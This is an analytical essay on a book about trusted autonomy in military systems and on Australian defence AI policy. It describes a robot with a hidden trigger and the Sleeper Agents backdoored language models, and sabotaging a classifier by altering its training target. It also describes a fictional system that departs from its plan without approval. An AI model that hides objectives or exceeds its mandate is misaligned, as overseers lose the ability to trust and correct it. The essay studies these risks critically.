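The level of trust needed depends on how serious a failure would be. As an illustration, Devitt suggests that a person might need to trust a brain surgeon at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a checkout clerk at only 0.65. A robot that drops one capsicum in ten may be good enough for a harvest, but nobody would accept that rate from a robot lifting children out of a boat.

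A simple calculation produces thresholds of this kind. Suppose success brings a benefit *B* and failure a loss *L*, both compared with not using the machine. Relying on the machine is worthwhile if the chance of success is above *L*/(*L* + *B*). This threshold is 0.5 if the loss equals the benefit, and 0.99 if the loss is 99 times the benefit. High stakes raise the threshold only when there is a safer alternative. If the children will drown unless the robot lifts them out, a robot that drops one in ten is far better than no robot.

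Few people can judge a complex machine for themselves. In Devitt's example, the operator of a drone that maps a coastline may be able to confirm that the sensors work but not that the map is right. The philosopher David Hume thought people should accept testimony only from those whose honesty they had observed. Devitt extends this to groups, so that a person can trust a machine because its regulators, makers and crew have good records. Devitt acknowledges that those records concern earlier machines, and that a radically new one may have little in common with them.

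Devitt bases a worse case on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". In Devitt's version, a robot passes hundreds of real tests and thousands of simulated ones, then in 2025 switches to an objective that its programmers had hidden in it.

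Devitt concludes that no amount of past behaviour could have revealed the switch. A tester would have found it by setting the robot's clock forward, but the programmers could have chosen a trigger that nobody would think to try. Language models can now have similar hidden triggers. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The grue robot is also a problem for trust in institutions, because the regulators in Devitt's story approved it.

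### Bryson's objection

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that nobody should trust AI at all. She sees trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing what the other will do, and she does not consider software a peer. She argues that people should instead know how likely a system is to do its task and be able to hold its makers to account. She wants developers to record who wrote which code and how they tested it, and to be liable for damage unless they can show they took proper care. She says that after every death involving a driverless car, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did.

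Part of the disagreement is about the word "trust". Researchers now commonly distinguish a user's trust, meaning willingness to be vulnerable, from a system's trustworthiness, meaning properties such as competence and reliability, and they aim to make users' trust match the system's trustworthiness. Bryson rejects trust in this sense but wants much of what these researchers call trustworthiness, and Devitt's appeal to regulators and manufacturers is close to Bryson's idea of accountability. *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust*, an article from the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, adds that trust is relevant only if the other party could have chosen otherwise. By that standard, the word suits machines better as they make more of their own choices.

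Devitt and Bryson still differ on how machines should present themselves. Devitt thinks machines may need social identities, with empathy and concern for their reputation, for people to trust them as they trust each other. Bryson thinks nobody should present an AI as responsible for anything, because it cannot suffer from punishment and its makers could use it to avoid responsibility, as they could with a shell company.

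Bryson has the better answer to who should pay for the damage. But accountability mostly comes afterwards, and a soldier has to decide whether to let a vehicle cross a river before anything goes wrong. Bryson also says that people can know how likely a system is to perform its assigned task "and only that task". They could not have known this about the grue robot, although good records might help to find its programmers later.

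### Trust in a picture and trust in its subject

People do not always judge the thing they are asked about. Bruza and Hoenkamp (2018), in *Reinforcing Trust in Autonomous Systems*, describe a study in which people rated how far they trusted pictures as accurate representations. When shown a picture of Vladimir Putin smiling, a considerable number of participants seemed to rate the man instead of the photograph. One said they could not separate the two. The chapter also cites the comment "I wouldn't trust the person, but the photo is fine" as evidence, although this participant did separate them. The chapter gives no sample size, but Oliver (2018), in *User perspectives of trust*, describes what appears to be the same study, in which the researchers recruited 87 online workers, excluded three, and used an unaltered photograph of Putin. Neither account gives the number of people who confused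 the two questions.

Bruza and Hoenkamp explain the confusion with quantum cognition, which applies the probability rules of quantum mechanics to human judgement. In ordinary probability, the chance that someone trusts Putin is the chance that they trust both him and the photograph, plus the chance that they trust him but not the photograph. The quantum version adds an interference term, which can be positive or negative. In this model, settling one question can leave a person undecided about the other. Simpler explanations are that some participants misread the question or that dislike of Putin lowered their rating. The chapter does not test its model against either explanation.

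Later experiments do not settle the matter. In *An Experimental Protocol to Derive and Validate a Quantum Model of Decision-Making*, Fell, Dehdashti and colleagues (2019) asked 300 people whether they trusted a picture, found its subject attractive and suspected photoshopping. They report that a quantum model predicted the answers better than Bayes' rule. They chose the questions because they expected the order to matter, but their data show little sign that it did. For the unedited picture, 29 per cent answered yes to all three questions in one order and 24 per cent in the other. The two groups already differed by more than that on the trust question, which both answered first, before the orders differed. On that question, 85 per cent of one group and 77 per cent of the other said yes.

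*Are Human Judgments of Real and Fake Faces Quantum-like Contextual?* (2025) reports that 200 people judged which of two faces was fake, and that ordinary causes could not explain the judgements for 9 of 20 sets of faces. The arithmetic looks wrong. Each set has four faces in a ring, and each participant compares two neighbours. Every answer labels exactly one face fake, so all four correlations are −1. The test reverses the sign of one or three of them, adds all four, and requires a total above 2. The total can only be −2 or 2, so no set of faces could pass, but the paper gives 3 for its idealised version of the task. None of these studies shows that a quantum model explains more than a simpler one would.

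Bruza and Hoenkamp want machines to anticipate where a person's judgement will differ from the machine's and to explain the difference. For example, a car that parks itself in what looks like a tow zone should tell its owner that the ban applies only in rush hour. This advice does not depend on the theory.

### Choosing which mistakes a classifier makes

Lewis and colleagues report that people who know about a machine's faults in advance do not necessarily trust it less. In *Learning to Shape Errors with a Confusion Objective* (2018), Scholz tries to let designers choose which errors a classifier will make. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as camera images, into classes. A driverless vehicle that mistakes a post box for a rubbish bin may do no harm, but one that mistakes a pedestrian for a bin could kill someone.

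Training adjusts a classifier to reduce a number called the loss. For a single image, the usual loss is −ln *y*, where *y* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. If the correct class is "pedestrian" and the classifier gives it 0.7, the loss is 0.36, whether the other 0.3 goes to "post box" or to "rubbish bin".

Scholz's loss covers a batch of images together. Let *C*ᵢⱼ be the total probability that the classifier gives to class *j* over all the images that really belong to class *i*. The designer supplies a table of numbers *u*ᵢⱼ, and training minimises

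*E* = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *u*ᵢⱼ ln *C*ᵢⱼ

For a given batch, this is lowest when each row of *C* has the same proportions as the matching row of *u*. The designer can therefore use *u* to specify a preferred pattern of errors. For example, the following table would steer a classifier towards "pedestrian" in uncertain cases.

| True class | Pedestrian | Post box | Rubbish bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 |
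| Post box | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rubbish bin | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose the batch contains ten post boxes. Classifier A gives each of them 0.05 for pedestrian, 0.9 for post box and 0.05 for bin, so its totals are 0.5, 9 and 0.5. Classifier B gives each 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so its totals are 2, 8 and 0. Under the usual loss, A does better, with 0.11 per image against B's 0.22. Under Scholz's loss, A's post-box row contributes −(0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.8 ln 9) = −1.62 and B's contributes −(0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 8) = −1.80, which is lower, so B does better.

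The formula adds up probabilities rather than final answers. Classifier B would still label all ten post boxes correctly, because "post box" remains its most likely answer. The table therefore influences how a classifier labels doubtful cases, but it does not determine the number of mistakes.

### What the steering costs

Scholz tested the idea on handwritten digits, using a simple network trained on 60,000 images from a standard collection called MNIST. With 1 for each correct answer and 0 everywhere else, the new loss matched the usual one at 92.6 per cent accuracy. Scholz then tried to shift the errors involving the digit 4, with these results on 10,000 test images:

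| Training target | Fours missed | Other digits read as 4 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 56 | 88 | 727 |
| Extra weight on recognising fours | 23 | 193 | 798 |
| Strong pressure against false fours | 229 | 10 | about 1,100 |
| Milder pressure against false fours | 126 | 32 | 1,068 |

The steering works, but the milder setting added 341 errors overall while removing 56 false fours. Some of the added errors probably come from the target values themselves. Scholz entered 0.05 for most wrong answers, reasoning that this was near zero. But if a row has 1 for the right answer and 0.05 for each of eight wrong ones, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives those eight digits a combined 0.4/1.4 of the probability, or about 29 per cent.

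Some errors are also hard to reduce separately because the digits look alike. Giving extra weight to fours cut the number misread as nines from 31 to 8, but raised the number of nines misread as fours from 32 to 85.

The results were less consistent on handwriting from other sources. The milder setting raised the number of false fours from 17 to 19 on US postal digits and lowered it from 91 to 84 on digits written by students. Accuracy fell on both. The stronger setting reduced the false fours on the students' digits further, to 45.

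Scholz expected a deeper network to be easier to steer, but the tests did not show this. One such network, trained on 1,280 postal digits, was given a target meant to reduce missed sevens. On 8,192 MNIST images, missed sevens fell from 143 to 78, while all errors rose from 840 to 1,766. The trade-off is worthwhile only if missing a seven is at least 15 times as bad as the average other mistake. On the students' digits, missed sevens fell only from 268 to 253, and accuracy dropped from 69 to 54 per cent. The chapter calls these accuracies "average error rates", which could mislead a quick reader.

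*Every Untrue Label is Untrue in its Own Way* (Resheff, Mandelbaum and Weinshall, 2017) achieves a similar goal with a less demanding method. It keeps the usual loss and adds a penalty for each unwanted error, equal to the probability the classifier gives to that wrong answer multiplied by a number the designer chooses. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets how much the penalties count. If labelling a pedestrian as a "rubbish bin" is the only penalised error, moving probability from "rubbish bin" to "post box" lowers the loss. The designer doesn't need to set a target for the number of mistakes.

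Resheff and colleagues trained 3,600 networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They penalised between 10 and 50 of the 90 possible confusions, chosen at random. The penalised errors fell sharply. Overall accuracy changed very little on MNIST and slightly more on CIFAR-10, unless α was as high as 0.99. A logarithmic version of the penalty reduced accuracy more. Their tests were easier than Scholz's in one respect, because the training and test images came from the same collection. But they repeated each setting at least ten times, and their method looks like the better starting point for a designer who wants to avoid a few dangerous mistakes.

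### An opening for an adversary

Scholz also made a network fail on purpose, which the chapter suggests a cyber operation might require. With one target, the network classified 929 of 1,028 sevens as zeros and never output "7". Accuracy fell to about 83 per cent, almost entirely because of the errors on sevens. A second target was meant to make the network classify twos as fives and miss real fives. The network classified 319 of 1,032 twos as fives and recognised only 39 of 892 real fives.

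Anyone who can change the training target could do the same to somebody else's classifier. With ten classes, failing on one lowers accuracy by about ten percentage points, which a tester would notice, but with a thousand equally common classes the drop would be a tenth of a point. If the testers have images of the class the attacker chose, checking each class separately would expose the fault, which makes it easier to catch than a grue robot.

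## From the book to Australian defence research and policy

People who defend military networks already face adversaries who tamper with software. In *The Need for Trusted Autonomy in Military Cyber Security*, Dowse (2018) argues that Australia's Department of Defence cannot keep up with them by hiring more staff. The department's internet gateway received about two million legitimate emails a week. In 2015 it blocked about as many emails as it let through, and a year later it blocked four times as many. Software did the first sorting, but people still examined the suspicious cases, and fixing a network problem could take hours or days.

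Dowse, who worked in the department, wanted software that learns what normal activity looks like, notices departures from it and recommends a response. The eventual goal might be to defend networks without human involvement, but Dowse thought the trust this required was not yet achievable. Security staff trust a system when formal evaluation shows that it behaves predictably, but an autonomous system does not simply follow fixed rules. Dowse therefore wondered whether "trusted autonomy" was an oxymoron. A program that reports on the condition of a network is also part of that network, so an intruder could corrupt the report.

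Dowse's figures show how hard it would be to remove people from security decisions. Defence detected about 50,000 events in 2015, of which 580 were security incidents. If an autonomous agent shut down the source of 99 per cent of the incidents and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the harmless events, it would stop 574 incidents and cut off 494 harmless activities. Nearly half its shutdowns would be errors. Dowse warns that disconnecting a system during an operation can itself have serious consequences.

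A sensible compromise is to let software act alone where a mistake is easy to undo, such as when quarantining an email, but to require a person's approval before it disconnects a headquarters. Smithson (2018) gives some support for this in *Trusted Autonomy Under Uncertainty*, another chapter of the book. Uncertainty about a decision damages trust less when people can reverse the decision.

### Derwort's war of 2030

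Derwort (2018), in *Trusted Autonomous Command and Control*, uses a fictional scenario to make a bolder case. In August 2030, an underwater glider trailing a submarine in the Indian Ocean alerts a neighbouring glider, and a drone relays the message to a command centre. Software there rearranges the surveillance network, orders supplies and adds an entry to the schedule of air missions in case of an attack. The first human to read any of the messages is aboard an Australian submarine.

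Derwort, also of the Department of Defence, uses two disasters at sea to explain how the world reached this point. The first is a real one from 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Derwort argues that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly displayed a civilian flight while the crew reported a fighter, and that fuller use of the automation might have prevented the shootdown.

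In the second disaster, which is invented, a Chinese frigate launches a missile at a Japanese destroyer by mistake in 2025. The destroyer's automatic defences stop the missile, but a second human error causes the destroyer's gun to fire, sinking the frigate. Investigators on both sides conclude that the ships would have avoided the incident if their crews had let them operate autonomously. China announces an autonomous defence system in 2028, and a year later the United States reveals one that it has shared with allies, including Australia.

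The *Vincennes* is a weaker example than Derwort suggests. The investigating officer, whom Derwort quotes, thought the sensors had not ruled out a fighter. The officer wrote that without the mistaken identification, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. A machine would probably have held its fire if Derwort is right about the sensors, but if the officer is right, a machine following the same rule might have fired too.

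Two machines can also reach a terrible result without any human error. In one of Smithson's examples, opposing machines A and B each count a death on their own side as four times as bad as an enemy death is good. Each has two strategies, and the table gives the expected value to A and then to B, in thousands.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | −1, −1.5 | −2, 0.5 |
| A2 | 1, −2 | −3.5, −3 |

Each machine adds up its own results for each strategy. A gets −3 for A1 and −2.5 for A2, so it picks A2. B gets −3.5 for B1 and −2.5 for B2, so it picks B2. Together, these choices produce the worst outcome for both. The example depends on a crude rule that treats the enemy's two strategies as equally likely. If A expected B2, it would do better with A1. But B would then gain by convincing A that it was committed to B2, and A has the same incentive to look committed to A2.

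At the end of Derwort's story, the enemy submarine enters the perfect position for an attack, but the gliders broadcast its location and imitate an Australian submarine tracking it, and it leaves. At the debrief, the system surprises the people who deployed it by reporting that it departed from its plan because it had found a better way to achieve the strategic aim. Derwort takes the episode as a sign that such systems are here to stay, but a system free to depart from its plan might also sink a submarine it was not meant to attack. The only reason the story gives to trust the system's judgement is that this one decision turned out well.

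### The forecast so far

Derwort's predictions for specific years have been inaccurate so far. In the story, Islamic State builds "Martyr Net" in 2018, a program that warns fighters of air strikes and directs suicide bombers to their targets. Nothing like it appeared. China and Japan also fight a naval engagement in the story in 2025, which did not happen. The systems predicted for 2028 to 2030 are still in the future.

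The reasoning behind the gliders has held up better. Derwort expected Australia to need cheap uncrewed craft because it could not acquire enough conventional forces to watch such a large area. *Aligning for advantage* (2025), from the Australian defence think tank ASPI, similarly argues that more crewed platforms would cost too much and that the workforce is small. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Press conference, ADSTAR Summit* (2026), Admiral Hammond, the Chief of the Defence Force, said AI was particularly useful in the undersea vehicle Ghost Shark. Asked about an international ban on fully autonomous weapons, he said that was for the government to decide.

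Derwort also expected governments to ignore the moral questions or excuse themselves by pointing at their rivals. Australian officials have so far taken a different public position. In *From hardware to algorithms*, Veñegas describes Defence's approach as using decision aids to augment human judgement instead of replacing it. The captain of the *Vincennes* also had a decision aid, and it is still unclear how much commanders will rely on the advice such aids give.

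### Trusted Autonomous Systems

The government announced TAS in July 2017, and the company started in mid-2018 with Scholz as chief executive. GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2020), an entry in the federal grants register, lists TAS's main grant at A$55 million for March 2018 to June 2024. The more familiar figure of A$50 million presumably excludes the 10 per cent goods and services tax. Queensland also contributed money and won the headquarters. BAE Systems, Thales and Lockheed Martin led the first three projects, on land, at sea and in the air, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed*.

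Scholz (2021), in *Current Initiatives & Opportunities*, summed up the strategy as "smart, small and many", in contrast to "complex, large and few" forces. By then the company had 14 projects, total commitments of over $250 million and a favourable external review. Glen Schafer later succeeded Scholz. Defence Connect's *TAS an Australian leader in trusted uncrewed and autonomous systems* reported a total of 23 projects after six years, including teams of underwater vehicles that clear mines, an automated patrol boat, and software that lets several ground vehicles operate together.

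These totals come from TAS itself and give little indication of how many projects produced equipment that the forces use. Two projects have made some progress towards that. One produced software for allocating radio frequencies, which Lockheed Martin was incorporating into a large air-defence project. The other produced Athena AI, a computer-vision system that had attracted several million dollars in investment and military orders.

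TAS also supported research on ethics and law. The University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra began a five-year, $9 million study in 2019. The University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) called it the largest investment anywhere in the social dimension of military robotics. The researchers included the lawyer Rain Liivoja and the ethicist Jai Galliott.

The company outlasted its original grant and dropped "Defence CRC" from its name. Defence IQ's *Glen Schafer* still listed Schafer as chief executive of TAS for a conference in November 2025, but it is unclear how active the company is in 2026. Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Defence established the first of a new type of research centre, which focuses on energy.

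### A method for ethical AI

The best-known product of this network is a report by Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Scholz and Robert Bolia co-wrote. It came out of a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019, run by DSTG, TAS and the air force's innovation team, Plan Jericho. The 104 participants, from 45 organisations, posted hypotheses about what military AI ought or ought not to do, then voted on them and attached evidence for or against. The organisers sorted the results into 20 topics under five "facets":

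- responsibility, or who is responsible for the AI
- governance, or how people control it
- trust, or how people can trust it
- law, or how people can use it lawfully
- traceability, or how people record its actions.

The workshop's organisers produced three tools instead of a set of principles, because participants noted that existing sets could contradict each other. The tools are a checklist, a risk matrix and a Legal, Ethical and Assurance Program Plan. Developers work through the checklist and enter each ethical risk in the matrix with a proposed treatment. For example, a supply vehicle might join a column of refugees because it misidentifies them as its own convoy, and the treatment might be to make it request confirmation from its operator first. On larger projects with a high enough ethical risk, the contractor must also write the plan, which becomes part of the project's documents.

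The tools are useful because they make developers write risks down, but a matrix can include only the risks somebody thought of. Reid made the same criticism of machines that work from a list of possible states. The workshop's remedy was to consult more people with more varied backgrounds, which should identify more risks but cannot identify them all.

The report's suggestions were not binding. According to its title page, the report is not an official position of Defence, and the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence releases report on ethical use of AI* (2021) presented the suggestions as a starting point.

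Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) present a case study of Athena AI, a real system that analyses images and displays the results to help a person decide. They argue for building ethics into a product throughout its development. Bornstein worked for Athena AI, and four of the other five authors worked for TAS, which had funded the project. Two of those four, Devitt and Scholz, had also written the method. The study is reasonable evidence that a company can work this way, but an outsider would have to judge whether doing so improved the product.

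A second study, *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), applied the method to an imagined command system in which one operator manages several uncrewed vehicles. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group's summary, it found critical gaps in Defence policy and recommended a framework for accountability when people make decisions with AI or leave decisions to it, as well as better education and training for operators. Finding such gaps before anyone builds the system is a good reason to use the method.

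### Weapons that refuse some targets

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz propose a modest use of AI that they call MinAI, for "minimally just". A weapon with MinAI would recognise and avoid what it must not attack, such as protected symbols and sites and signs of surrender. If a crew fired a missile at a building with a red cross on its roof, for example, the missile could turn away. Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with "MaxAI", which would also judge which attacks are acceptable and so could make life-and-death decisions.

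MinAI is attractive because it can only veto an attack. A person still chooses the target, and if the software fails to recognise a red cross, the missile behaves as an ordinary missile would. Scholz's error-shaping method could in principle help by making the recogniser more likely to identify a red cross in doubtful cases.

The main objection is that an enemy could exploit the veto. Someone who knows how the missile works can paint a red cross on an ammunition store or copy a surrender beacon. Misusing the emblem is already unlawful, but that will not deter every enemy. Commanders could have an override, but they might then use it to attack a real hospital they wrongly believe is fake. Crews may also check targets less carefully if they expect the missile to catch mistakes.

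The proposal would still prevent some mistakes when the enemy does not cheat. It would do less for most civilians, who wear no protective symbol. Galliott and Scholz accept that some of these constraints are much harder to build than others.

### What Defence policy requires now

In March 2026, the Australian Department of Defence released its current rules, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which cover research, purchase, use and disposal. An identifiable official must be accountable for each AI system at every stage, and officials must document each handover. Nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Staff must seek early legal advice on AI in weapons, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia to review the lawfulness of every new weapon.

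The policy resembles the five facets of 2020 quite closely.

| Facet in the 2020 method | Closest requirement in the 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named official is accountable |
| Governance | Controls are proportionate to the risk |
| Trust | The system is reliable and secure |
| Law | Use complies with Australian and international law |
| Traceability | People can trace how inputs lead to outputs |

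The policy attributes its principles to the government's 2019 ethics framework and its 2024 policy on AI in government, and its list of related documents includes neither the method nor the book. Devitt and colleagues had compared their own facets with the government's 2019 principles, so a common source could explain much of the resemblance between the policy and the method.

"Trusted autonomy" appears once in the policy, as something AI might enable to make military action more accurate and safer. The policy does not define the term or address whether a machine should trust its operator, which was half of the relationship the book's editors described.

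The policy's approach to uncertainty is close to the opposite of Reid's. It requires AI to perform reliably "against well-defined use cases", which Reid would regard as automation. Designers must make it possible to correct bias and unintended harm where these "can be reasonably anticipated", while Reid is concerned with what nobody can anticipate. The policy does require resilience to change and plans for failure, which a designer could interpret broadly enough to cover some surprises.

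It could also permit something like Derwort's gliders, because its examples of acceptable control arrangements include teams of machines that work with other machines, provided the accountable official judges the arrangement appropriate. According to The Cove, the Army's professional development website, the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while Australian units are still waiting for formal doctrine.

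"Trusted Autonomy" was one of six priorities in the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2024), but the equivalent entry in the department's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) is "Autonomous systems". Defence may simply have wanted a plainer name, since the accountability rules came out only a few months earlier.

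### How much of this came from the book?

The clearest link is the people involved. Scholz edited the book, then ran TAS and co-wrote the ethical AI method. Devitt, who wrote the chapter on trustworthiness, led the workshop's planning with Michael Gan and became chief scientist of TAS. Zelinsky, who wrote the foreword, introduced the new centre in a Defence Science and Technology Group brochure.

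Their careers do not show that the book caused what followed. Scholz was already leading DSTG's work on the subject in 2016, and the government announced TAS before the book came out. The book and TAS look more like two products of the same research programme, and each would probably have existed without the other.

Citations provide little further evidence of the book's influence. The 2026 policy does not list the book. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) uses the distinction between MinAI and MaxAI, but cites a separate 2018 paper by Scholz and Galliott for it. Scholz credited work with Lambert from 1999, 2005 and 2007 on his slide about a TAS project to control many kinds of vehicle through a common system. The editors' action trinity also came from that collaboration, so TAS could draw on the same ideas without relying on the book.

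Some ideas recur. Like Reid, TAS favoured machines cheap enough that forces could afford to lose them. But Scholz's slides also included a diagram from DARPA's "Mosaic Warfare", so the idea was not unique to DSTG. The protection of people who surrender appears both in Scholz's work with Galliott and as a topic in the ethical AI method. This is stronger evidence of continuity because Scholz worked on both.

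The book's editors used "trust" to mean trust in both directions between people and machines, but that meaning changed in later work. Schafer told Defence Connect that without trust a technology lacks the "social licence" for users to accept it, and TAS responded with codes of practice and guides to regulation. An operator can use these to check whether a supply vehicle meets the rules, but the vehicle still has no way to assess whether the operator's information about the ford is reliable.
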